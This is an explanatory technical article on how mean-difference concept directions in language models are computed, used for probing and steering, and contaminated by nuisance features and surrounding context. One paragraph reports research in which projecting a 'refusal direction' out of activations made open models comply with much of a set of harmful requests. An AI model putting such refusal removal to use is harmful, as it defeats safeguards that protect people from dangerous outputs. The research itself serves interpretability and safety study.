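# How averaging over contexts contaminates mean-difference concept directions

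## What is a mean-difference direction, and what is it used for?

A mean-difference direction is a vector that represents a concept, such as anger or refusal, inside a language model. To compute one, a researcher runs the model on texts that show the concept and texts that do not, and records the model's internal numbers, called activations. The researcher then averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The vector can help to detect the concept in new text, push the model's behaviour towards or away from it, and study how models come to refuse requests. Papers also call it difference-in-means, DiffMean, the mass-mean direction or the contrastive activation addition vector. The method requires access to a model's internals, so most published evidence comes from open models with up to a few tens of billions of parameters.

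### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, often a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the layers as reading from it and writing to it. An activation is the value of the sum for one token at one layer.

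A token's activation can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In Jørgensen and Hansen's example, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", the model cannot separate the two meanings at the word "bar" because the words that distinguish them come later. The activation at the last token of a text can hold information about everything before it.

Much work on model internals assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Activations from texts that show the concept should then lie further along that direction than activations from other texts. The assumption fits yes-or-no concepts best. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested concepts with many possible values, such as animals and countries. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, a single mean-difference direction scored 1.04 out of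 2 on a measure that combines presence of the concept, fluency, relevance and variety. A method that kept several mean differences and a central point scored 1.59.

### The formula and the choices it leaves open

Write h for an activation and v for the direction. The formula is

v = (average of h over the positive set) − (average of h over the negative set)

where the positive set holds the examples with the concept and the negative set holds the examples that the researcher contrasts with them. If the examples come in matched pairs, averaging the difference within each pair gives the same vector, since it makes no difference whether one subtracts first or averages first.

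The mean-difference formula does not specify which layer to use. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tried the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model in turn and found that steering improved towards the middle layers, peaked around layer 13, and then declined. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, chose layers by estimating how strongly each candidate vector would change the model's next-token predictions. They skipped the early layers, where activations mostly reflect which token is present.

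A text has many tokens, so the researcher must also decide which tokens' activations to use. Some researchers use only the last token. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, average over all the tokens of a prompt, which is called mean pooling. Venhoff and colleagues wanted a direction for a behaviour that occurs in only part of a text, so they used the tokens where it occurs and the token just before it starts.

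Choosing the negative set requires the most judgement. It may contain opposites of the positive examples, or neutral text. Venhoff and colleagues had no matched opposites and subtracted the average over their whole dataset. Xenos and colleagues work with several concepts at once and subtract the grand mean, which is the average of all the class averages. For example, in a set of emotions, the direction for anger is the average for anger minus the average across all the emotions. Each emotion counts equally, however many examples it has.

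### Angles and projections

As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers, the first larger for texts about football and the second larger for angry texts. If the positive set averages (5, 6) and the negative set averages (2, 2), the mean-difference direction is (3, 4), which has length 5.

Cosine similarity measures how well two directions align. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. Its value is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine similarity of (3, 4) is 3/5, or 0.6, with the pure football direction (1, 0) and 4/5, or 0.8, with the pure anger direction (0, 1). In a real activation space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.2 would already be a clear overlap.

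The projection of a vector onto a direction is its component along that direction. The component of (3, 4) along the football direction is 3. Projecting out the football direction means subtracting this component, which turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), a vector with no component along that direction.

### Reading, steering and refusal

The first use of a mean-difference direction is to read a concept from activations. A linear probe does this by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and comparing it with a threshold. Alain and Bengio introduced such probes for image models, according to the history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Marks and Tegmark later used the mean difference as the weights of a probe for true and false statements. The mean-difference probe did worse than logistic regression, the usual way of training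 a probe, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and about as well on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) applies the same method to a model's attempts at solving problems. It subtracts the average activation over failing attempts from the average over passing ones, then scores each new attempt by its projection onto the resulting direction. The usual measure of such a score's quality is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

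Steering means adding a multiple of the direction v to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Venhoff and colleagues built a direction for backtracking, which is when a reasoning model drops one approach to a problem and tries another. Adding it made three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models backtrack more on unseen tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

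To study refusal, researchers use harmful requests as the positive set and harmless ones as the negative set, and call the mean difference the refusal direction. They can test whether this direction helps cause refusal by projecting it out of the activations as the model runs. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) did this in *SteeringSafety* with three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the two larger models, removing the direction closed more than half of the gap between the original rate of compliance with harmful requests and full compliance. They also cite earlier findings that adding the direction makes models refuse requests of every kind. A separate literature examines what else the refusal direction contains.

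### How well it works

Part of the method's appeal is convenience. *TopoSteer* (2026) uses it because the formula has no settings to tune, it is standard practice, and earlier experiments found it more effective for changing behaviour than directions taken from probes. It also needs little data. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the mean difference kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few training examples, while several trained methods needed many more.

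The best-known evidence in its favour comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared methods on two versions of Google's open Gemma-2 model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Wu, Arora and colleagues generated 144 training examples for each of 500 concepts, half with the concept and half without. For detection, each method had to tell held-out texts with the concept from texts without it, some of which used a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score combined the three grades and was zero if any of them was zero.

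| Method in AxBench | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The top three detection scores do not differ significantly, so simple subtraction matches trained classifiers at detection. It also beats the principal component (the direction of greatest variation) and the sparse autoencoder (a network that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled text), neither of which uses the labels. In the steering column, the mean difference does better than the probe, but asking the model to include the concept works far better than either. The table may rank sparse autoencoders too low, since Jørgensen and Hansen found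 that they steer much better when researchers label their features more carefully.

Im and Li make the strongest case for using the mean difference as a steering vector. They look for the single vector v that, when added to every negative activation h₋, minimizes the average squared distance to its positive partner h₊. Setting the derivative to zero gives the average of h₊ − h₋, which is the mean difference, whatever the shape of the data. The proof is about distance between activations and does not cover behaviour. The resulting vector also includes every average difference between the two sets, even unintended ones.

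Im and Li tested seven behaviours, all on one 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. With multiple-choice questions, the mean difference worked best for all seven. For refusal, it raised the average probability of the desired answer to 88%, compared with 79% for a direction from a trained classifier and about 64% for one from principal components. With open-ended questions, the mean difference worked best for four behaviours and the classifier's direction for the other three, once by a wide margin. Im and Li also report that, for one behaviour, the classifier's vector pointed in much the same direction as the mean difference but was much shorter. Because they limited how much they scaled up any vector, some of the mean difference's multiple-choice advantage may come from its length.

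Later comparisons are more mixed. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steered four models on eleven tasks, with one fixed strength per task. The mean difference had the best average accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a logistic probe had the best on Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-70B. Xenos and colleagues found that a principal-component method scored higher than the mean difference on AxBench concepts (0.49 to 0.41 on Qwen3-8B and 0.53 to 0.48 on Gemma-2-9B) but lower on personality traits in Gemma-2-9B. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and concluded that those without training, including the mean difference, generally achieve their effect with more side effects than trained methods do. In one of their tests on Gemma-2-2B, the mean difference raised the concept score by 0.31 points and prompting raised it by 0.96.

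The detection result has held up better. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports little difference between mean-difference and logistic probes on most styles of text. On clinical notes, which use shorthand very unlike textbook prose, the mean-difference probe scored higher on all four models, by an average of 0.07 AUROC.

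The mean difference is not necessarily the only correct direction for a concept. *TopoSteer* notes that if each set forms a bell-shaped cloud, the best direction for telling them apart also depends on how widely activations spread along each axis, which the subtraction ignores. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also cautions that the line used for steering may not be the one that best separates the two sets. Moreover, a vector can change behaviour as intended without representing the concept faithfully. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a mean-difference vector for sentiment with a principal-component vector in a Llama model. Their cosine similarity was −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, but their effects on behaviour were statistically equivalent.

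### The problem with the two sets

The subtraction keeps whatever differs on average between the two sets, and in practice the sets always differ in more than the concept. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones. The positive examples also came only from the genre that suited the concept (prose, code or mathematics), while the negative ones came from all three. A classifier that only counted words and had no access to activations reached an AUROC of 0.914 on the same detection task, though part of that score probably reflects concepts closely tied to particular words. Siu and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless requests from two different published collections, which can easily differ in topic, length and phrasing as well as in harm. Everything in an example other than the concept is its context, and a nuisance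 feature is a feature of the context that the researcher does not want in the direction. When a nuisance feature is more common in one set than in the other, it becomes part of the mean difference, and that part is the contamination. In the toy example, the direction (3, 4) gives a calm football report a higher anger score than an equally calm text about something else, because the angry texts were about football more often.

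## What does averaging over examples cancel, and what does it keep?

Averaging cancels random noise and whatever is equally common in the positive and negative sets. It keeps every feature that is more common in one set than in the other, in proportion to the difference in frequency. This follows from assuming that each feature of a text adds its own fixed vector to the activation.

### The additive model

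Suppose that an activation h is the sum

h = c + y v + x₁b₁ + x₂b₂ + … + ε

The constant c is the same for every text. The vector v is the concept's own contribution, and y is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Each nuisance feature, such as a topic or a phrase in the prompt, has a vector b and an indicator x, which is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The noise ε averages to zero.

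In the positive set, y is always 1. If the first nuisance feature appears in a share p₁ of the positive examples, its switch averages p₁, so it adds p₁b₁ to the average activation. In the negative set, y is always 0 and the same feature adds q₁b₁, where q₁ is its share of the negative examples. Let d be the mean difference that a researcher computes from the two sets. Subtracting the averages gives

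expected d = v + (p₁ − q₁)b₁ + (p₂ − q₂)b₂ + …

Subtracting the means cancels the constant and any nuisance feature that is equally frequent in both sets, even one that appears in most of the examples. Features with unequal frequencies remain as the terms after v, which are the contamination. Fixed wording that appears in every positive example and no negative one has a frequency gap of 1, so its whole vector enters the direction. Researchers have measured the size of this effect in practice.

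The earlier example of football and anger fits this model. Suppose anger adds (0, 4) and football adds (5, 0). If 80% of the angry texts and 20% of the calm ones are about football, the formula gives (0, 4) + 0.6 × (5, 0) = (3, 4). This is the same direction as before, even though the anger vector has no football component.

Theoretical work on concept directions often starts from a similar sum. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) write an image network's activation as a constant plus concept vectors plus "distractors", their word for noise and unrelated information. They assume that a distractor's strength does not depend on whether the concept is present, which makes every p equal to its q. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse the mean difference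 in a simplified language model and assume that each text contains tokens from only one concept. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and adopt it to study steering strength separately from mixed concepts. Both assumptions are reasonable for their purposes, but they exclude contamination from the analysis.

### How far a topic can tilt the direction

In a two-dimensional example, the concept vector is (2, 0) and the topic vector is (0, 5). If 60% of the positive examples and 40% of the negative ones are on the topic, the contamination has length (0.6 − 0.4) × 5 = 1, and the expected mean difference is (2, 1). Its cosine similarity with the concept vector is 2/√(2² + 1²), or 0.89. With topic frequencies of 90% and 10%, the contamination has length 4 and the cosine similarity falls to 0.45.

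Even with a value of 0.89, the direction can be a poor probe. With (2, 1) as the probe's weights, the concept raises a text's score by 2 × 2 = 4, while the topic raises it by 1 × 5 = 5. A text on the topic without the concept will tend to score higher than a text with the concept on some other topic. With frequencies of 90% and 10%, the topic raises the score by 20 and the concept raises it by 4. In the milder case, the direction works better for steering than for probing, since adding (2, 1) moves the activation twice as far along the concept as along the topic. In the more severe case, steering moves the activation twice as far along the topic as along the concept.

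The size of the contamination is the gap in frequency multiplied by the length of the nuisance vector, so a tiny gap can do damage if the vector is long. With a topic vector of length 100, a gap of two percentage points would give contamination of length 2, the same length as the concept vector. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe this problem in recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. Artefacts in these recordings can be much stronger than the brain signal under study, so even an artefact that is only weakly correlated with the experimental condition may stand out more than the signal when researchers compare conditions.

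Many small gaps can also add up. If 25 nuisance features have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 2, and each has a gap of 20 percentage points, then each contributes a length of only 0.4. Together they contribute √25 × 0.4 = 2, again as much as the concept. A researcher who checked the features one at a time would find a cosine similarity of about 0.14 between the direction and each feature's vector.

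### What more examples can fix

With n examples in each set, the random error in the mean difference is proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many examples cut it to a tenth. The contamination does not depend on n, so with more examples the mean difference becomes a more precise estimate of v plus the contamination.

To compare the two, suppose that the activations in the topic example have 4,096 dimensions and that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. Noise then adds an error of length about 0.9 to the mean difference with 100 examples per set, and about 0.09 with 10,000. The table gives the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the concept vector when the topic frequencies are exactly as stated.

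| Topic frequency (positive / negative) | Length of contamination | Cosine, 100 examples per set | Cosine, 10,000 examples per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 60% / 40% | 1 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 90% / 10% | 4 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 100% / 0% | 5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Extra data removes almost all of the error in the first row but hardly any in the third. Recomputing the direction on fresh samples from the same two sources would give nearly the same vector each time, so stability across samples is not evidence that a direction is uncontaminated.

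Nuisance frequencies also vary by chance, especially in small sets. If half of the texts in each source are on the topic, two random samples of 100 will typically differ by about seven percentage points, which adds contamination of length 0.35 in the example. With samples of 10,000, the typical gap is 0.7 points and the contamination is a tenth as long.

An experiment on corrupted training data shows the same contrast in real models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) computed mean-difference directions for six behaviours, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking, in three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They used 800 pairs of responses for each behaviour and tested three ways of replacing up to 40% of the pairs.

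First, Anderson and colleagues replaced some of the pairs with sentences made of random characters. These should add nothing to the difference on average, so replacing a share r of the pairs should multiply the vector's length by 1 − r without changing its direction. They found that the vector was shorter but its cosine similarity with the original direction had barely changed. Second, they swapped the labels within some pairs. A swapped pair contributes −v instead of v, so the expected length is multiplied by 1 − 2r, which leaves a fifth of it when r is 40%. Again, the length changed much more than the angle. Third, they inserted pairs that demonstrated a different behaviour. This turned the direction towards the inserted behaviour, and steering with it could induce that behaviour as well.

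Steering tolerated most corruption up to about 10 to 20% of the data, and in a separate test it worked over a range of angles around the original direction. So moderate contamination doesn't necessarily ruin a steering vector. But the third kind of corruption had the strongest effect, and it is the most similar to an unbalanced topic because it repeatedly adds the same unwanted difference.

### When the concept depends on its context

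The additive model assumes that a concept contributes the same vector v everywhere. Suppose instead that one nuisance feature changes how the model represents the concept, and write g for the extra vector that appears only when both are present:

h = c + y v + x b + x y g + ε

The expected mean difference becomes v + (p − q)b + p g. Balancing the sets so that p equals q removes the middle term and leaves v + p g. The concept contributes v in texts without the feature and v + g in texts with it, so v + p g is its average effect over the contexts in the sample and may not equal its effect in any one of them.

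For example, suppose a concept adds (2, 0) in news articles and (0, 2) in fiction. If both sets are half news and half fiction, the mean difference is (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each effect. If both sets are 80% news, the mean difference is (1.6, 0.4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the news effect and 0.24 with the fiction effect. In each case the two sets have the same mix of genres, so neither direction is contaminated, but two researchers using different mixes would get different vectors for the same concept.

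Language models do have such interactions. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied words that can belong to different grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun or a verb. They split the average activation for each word in each class into the grand mean, a part for the word, a part for the class, and a remainder specific to that word in that class. Subtracting one class part from another gives a mean difference in which every word counts equally on both sides. In six pretrained models, the remainder was consistently present and grew from layer to layer. It also contained information about grammatical class that the shared class part lacked, so even a balanced direction for "verb" misses some of what the model encodes about verbs.

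Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages. Some of these languages were purely additive, meaning that they had no effects specific to particular combinations of word and class. Networks with a nonlinear layer often developed a small interaction anyway. Even at the widest layer, its median share of the representation was about 0.6%, but it was statistically detectable in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Linear networks cannot develop such an interaction. Nonlinear layers may therefore cause some departure from additivity themselves, though this experiment gives no reason to expect a large one.

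A model may also depend on interactions to do its task. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts about the lengths of events. One such prompt describes an event that runs from January to March and asks in which month an equally long event starting in May ends. They varied the three months independently and split the activation at the last token into a mean, a part for each month alone, and interaction parts for each pair of months and for all three. The split is exact, and each interaction part averages to zero over all values of any one of its months, so a balanced mean difference for a single month contains none of the interaction parts.

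Removing the interaction between the first two months sharply reduced accuracy around layers 15 to 17, and removing the three-way interaction did the same in later layers. When Arora and colleagues kept only the mean and the three-way interaction in those later layers, the model did better than with its full activation. The task was built to require a relation between words, so the result does not imply that anger or refusal depends on context to the same degree.

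Steering adds another dependence on context, because later layers could respond differently to the same vector in different texts, even if the concept contributed that vector to every activation. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how much a small step along a direction raises the total probability of words associated with a concept, using 50 concepts and four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The effect is approximately the product of three factors: how strongly the step changes the model's output, how much room the context leaves for the concept's words to become more likely, and how well the change in output matches those words.

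The direction that best promoted a concept varied substantially between contexts. When the third factor was low, a fixed direction could even suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The model's output was also sensitive to only a few directions at a time, typically the equivalent of 23 to 47 out of several thousand, and these changed with the context. Poor steering on some texts is therefore weak evidence of contamination, since an uncontaminated direction could also steer poorly there.

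An older result is hard to explain with the additive model alone. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that steering effects vary widely between inputs and that steering has the opposite of the intended effect on many of them. Part of the variation depended on whether A or B marked the answer that showed the behaviour. But the training data had equal numbers of each, so any fixed vector for the letter should have cancelled. The answer letter may change how the model responds to the steering vector, which balancing the data cannot prevent.

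### Does a trained classifier escape?

A researcher can train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights as the direction, instead of subtracting averages. These weights serve a different purpose from the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues made this distinction for brain recordings, using the terms "pattern" and "filter". A pattern describes where a signal appears in the data and how strongly. A filter is a set of weights that extracts the signal as accurately as possible.

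In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus a heartbeat and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the second sensor records no signal. A sensor may therefore have a large filter weight only because it helps remove noise.

In a second example, two classes have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise is correlated across the two sensors. The mean difference is (3, 0), which correctly places all of the signal in the first sensor. The best linear classifier gives twice as much weight to the second sensor, even though that sensor has no signal. This weighting is better for detection, since the classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone.

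In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied this distinction to concept directions in image networks, which they call concept activation vectors. They also proved that the pattern for a yes-or-no label is exactly the mean difference. The pattern is the covariance of the activations with the label, divided by the variance of the label. If the label is coded as 1 or 0 and s is the share of positive examples, the covariance is s(1 − s) times the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The label's variance is also s(1 − s), so the division leaves the mean difference.

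Toy experiments by Pahde and colleagues show how a classifier can miss the concept even in clean data. Each point had two coordinates, and the concept changed only the first. When they multiplied the first coordinate by 1,000, the mean difference grew with it and still pointed along the first axis. The logistic regression weight on that coordinate shrank by the same factor, because a small weight on a large number gives the same prediction. This turned the classifier's direction away from the concept.

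In another test, they added noise along a slanted line, and the classifier tilted away from the noise, which reduced its effect. By their formula, noise along a 45-degree line plus background noise with a variance of 0.5 gives weights proportional to (1, −0.5), about 27 degrees from the concept direction. The expected mean difference is still (1, 0), which is the concept direction.

The advantage also appeared in larger tests. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors with a weak signal and a distractor six times as strong. Patterns correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the classifiers' filters. Pahde and colleagues inserted artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, into medical images and compared each image's activations with and without the insertion. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the mean difference was closer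 than the classifier to the change the concept caused, but the classifier was better at telling the images apart.

This helps to explain why the better direction depends on its use. Doumanoglou and colleagues describe the pattern as the direction for writing a concept into an activation and the filter as the direction for reading it out. Steering writes a concept into an activation, so the mean difference should work better for it. In AxBench, the mean difference did steer better than a linear probe, although the two were equally good at detection. Shafran and Geva found that a step along a mean-difference direction had 26% more influence on a model's output than an equal step along a probe's direction.

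All of this assumes that the distractors are independent of the label. Pahde and colleagues prove that such noise, the case p = q in the additive model, leaves the expected pattern unchanged, but they leave correlated concepts to future work. Haufe and colleagues state that when two processes are correlated, neither patterns nor filters can disentangle them.

A classifier can still reduce the problem. Linear discriminant analysis, the classifier in the second brain-recording example, gives less weight to features that vary a lot within each set. To compare the methods, we use the earlier concept vector of length 2 and topic vector of length 5, and add noise with a variance of 1 along each axis. The table shows how much the concept and the topic each raise a text's score under each method, with the classifier's weights scaled so that the concept always adds 4.

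| Topic frequency (positive / negative) | Mean difference: concept, topic | Classifier: concept, topic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 60% / 40% | 4, 5 | 4, 0.7 |
| 90% / 10% | 4, 20 | 4, 6.2 |
| 100% / 0% | 4, 25 | 4, 25 |

With a mild imbalance, each set contains many examples on and off the topic, so the classifier gives the topic little weight. At 90% and 10%, the topic still counts for more than the concept. When the topic and the concept overlap completely, the topic no longer varies within either set, and the classifier does no better than subtraction. Noisier activations also reduce the classifier's advantage, because they make the topic a more useful clue to the label. Converting the classifier's filter back into a pattern does not help either. Haufe and colleagues show that, for this classifier, the conversion returns the covariance of the data with the label, which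 points along the original mean difference.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), from the same research group as Pahde, later documented the problem for patterns in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They computed pattern directions for 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. Attributes that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, had similar directions, and they warn that adding "necktie" to an image could also add a moustache. Some of this similarity may reflect real overlap in how the network represents the attributes, so it does not measure contamination alone.

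When a concept and a nuisance feature always occur together, the examples contain only their sum, v + b, and no method can separate the two from those examples alone. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case close to this limit, in which steering vectors contrast a model's successes with its failures on a task with two answer labels, entailment and contradiction. Because the failures cluster on one label, the mean difference is expected to capture the difference between the labels. Using the first principal component instead led to the same failure. Separating the concept from the label requires either other examples, chosen or weighted so that label frequencies match between successes and failures, or a separate estimate of b to project out.

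## How does the surrounding text get into an average?

Attention copies information from earlier tokens into later ones, so each activation carries traces of the text before it. Averaging cancels the traces that vary at random and keeps those of words that usually come before the token. The researcher's choice of which tokens to take activations from determines which traces enter a mean-difference direction. The first token of a text can have an activation large enough to dominate an average, so it needs special care.

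### What an attention head adds

Each layer of a language model has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position j, a head gives a weight a to every position up to and including j, and these weights sum to 1. It also computes a vector u, called a value, from the activation at each of those positions. The head then adds

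a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aⱼuⱼ

to the activation at position j. At the word "match" in "the football match", a weight of 0.2 on "football" adds a fifth of that word's value vector to the activation for "match". Later layers read the updated activation and can pass the trace on to other tokens.

### The average activation of a word

What do these additions amount to over many texts? Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied this for token types, which are entries in a model's vocabulary, such as "October". The centroid of a token type is its average activation at a given layer over all its occurrences in a large collection of text. For each head, they measured P(s, t), the average share of attention that tokens of type s give to tokens of type t. The head's average addition to the centroid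 of s is then approximately

the sum over all t of P(s, t) × u(cₜ)

where cₜ is the centroid of t and u(cₜ) is the value that the head computes from it. The formula assumes that the attention a token receives is unrelated to the value it carries in that text. It also assumes that the value of an average activation is close to the average of the values.

For example, suppose a head gives "football" a weight of 0.2 whenever that word comes before "match", and the value of "football" is (10, 0). Each such occurrence of "match" gains (2, 0). If "football" comes before 70% of the occurrences in the positive set, the average activation for "match" in that set contains 0.7 × (2, 0) = (1.4, 0). If it comes before 20% of the occurrences in the negative set, the average for that set contains 0.2 × (2, 0) = (0.4, 0). The mean difference then includes (1, 0) from "football", even though the researcher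 recorded activations only at the word "match". In the additive model, (2, 0) is the nuisance vector b, and 0.7 and 0.2 are its frequencies p and q.

Adler and colleagues tested the formula on the 1,000 most frequent token types in each model's vocabulary, which cover about two-thirds of ordinary text. They started with the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. At each layer, they added the heads' average contributions, applied the feed-forward network once to the result, and passed the output to the next layer. They compared these predictions with the real centroids after subtracting the average over all token types from each. The table gives the cosine similarity, averaged over layers, for their method and three simpler ones.

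| Basis of the prediction | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention between token types | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Counts of which words occur within five words of each other | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| Each token on its own, without context | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| The same attention pattern for every token type | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |

In Qwen, leaving out the context lowers the similarity from 0.82 to 0.52, so typical neighbours have a large effect on a word's average. The effect is smaller in GPT-2, where a token on its own reaches 0.80. The fourth method gives every word the same mixture of neighbours and does no better than leaving context out, so the improvement depends on each word having its own usual neighbours. Simple counts of neighbouring words come second in the two smaller models. They score low in Qwen because the calculation is numerically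 unstable, so that score is weak evidence about the counts themselves.

The predictions were less accurate for two Llama models. The error came from applying the feed-forward network to an average activation instead of to each activation separately. It did not come from attention, because the formula predicted attention's average output about equally well in all five models, with cosine similarities of 0.78 to 0.87.

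A token's usual neighbours are a poorer guide to individual texts. In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, Adler and colleagues replaced each attention head's output for frequent tokens with a prediction based on its average behaviour. Early in training, this barely changed how good the models' next-token predictions were. Later, it made the predictions increasingly worse, because the models had learned to use information specific to each text.

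Researchers sometimes average over varied contexts on purpose. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) represented each of 5,000 nouns by its average activation over 50 sentences from the web. They also recorded each noun's activation in one fixed prompt that asked for the word's meaning. Averaging dilutes the peculiarities of each sentence but keeps traces of the words that usually appear near the noun. In the fixed prompt, every noun follows the same words, so these words contribute to the difference between two nouns' activations only if they interact with the nouns.

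### Carry-over from the preceding word

Context can affect an activation much more than the concept under study does. In the study of words such as "walk" described earlier, Houghton and colleagues found that 56% to 72% of the variation between tokens at the deepest layer was specific to the context of each occurrence. The shared difference between nouns and verbs, or between subjects and objects, accounted for only 1% to 3%. Even a modest imbalance in context between two sets could therefore outweigh the grammatical difference.

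Houghton and colleagues also tested whether the preceding text explains the interaction, which is the part of "walk" as a verb that neither "walk" in general nor verbs in general account for. Nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to", so the interaction might contain only traces of those words. To estimate these traces, they fitted a linear map W that predicts the activation at one token from the activation at the token before it:

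hₜ ≈ W hₜ₋₁

The map's training data excluded pairs whose second word was one of the words under study, so it could learn what models generally carry forward from one token to the next, but nothing specific to "walk". Houghton and colleagues then applied the map to the token before each use of "walk" and compared the predicted interaction with the real one.

At the deepest layer, carry-over explained only 8% to 21% of the interaction across the six models, which had 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It explained none of the interaction when the words were deliberately mismatched. Carry-over explained more in the earlier layers of three models trained on the amount of language a child might encounter, reaching 44% a quarter of the way through the network. In the three Pythia models, its share was small at every depth. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network changed the results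 by no more than three percentage points.

The remaining 79% to 92% depends on context too. Both uses of "walk" start from the same word, so the model must use the preceding text to tell them apart. The test separates information the model carries forward in the same way whatever the next word is from information it computes by combining the context with the word. The test covered only the interaction and did not measure how much of the shared noun–verb direction, which is the mean difference, comes from carry-over.

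### Verb preferences in averaged steering vectors

An unwanted trace in an average can also change how a steering vector works. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied the choice between "I gave her a book" and "I gave a book to her". Verbs differ in how strongly they favour one form over the other, which linguists call verb bias.

Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B sequences of several sentences, with each sequence using one of 22 verbs in one form. The sentences in a sequence shared no content words except the verb. For each verb and form, the researchers recorded the activation at the verb in the last sentence, before the model had seen which form that sentence would take, and averaged it over 10 sequences. They added the resulting steering vector at the verb of a new sentence that had a different verb and no examples before it.

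At the tested layers from layer 15 of 40 onwards, vectors from "to" sentences raised the model's preference for the "to" form with every verb, and vectors from the other form lowered it, as intended. But the vectors also carried the bias of the verb in the examples. Vectors from verbs that usually take "to" pushed the model further towards "to", whichever form the examples used. Averaging over 10 sequences could not remove this bias because all 10 used the same verb.

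Zhou and colleagues edited this trace and confirmed that it affected the model's choices. They fitted a regression that predicts a verb's bias from its steering vectors, then moved each vector along the fitted direction. When they reversed the biases, so that a bias of 0.8 became 0.2, the verbs that had pushed the model most towards "to" now pushed it least. When they gave every vector the same extreme bias, the differences between verbs almost disappeared.

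These steering vectors are plain averages, with no negative set subtracted. Subtracting the average for the other form would cancel a verb's fixed contribution only if both sets used the same verbs equally often. The verb appeared both in the earlier sentences and at the token where Zhou and colleagues recorded the activation, so the experiment doesn't separate carry-over from the word's own contribution.

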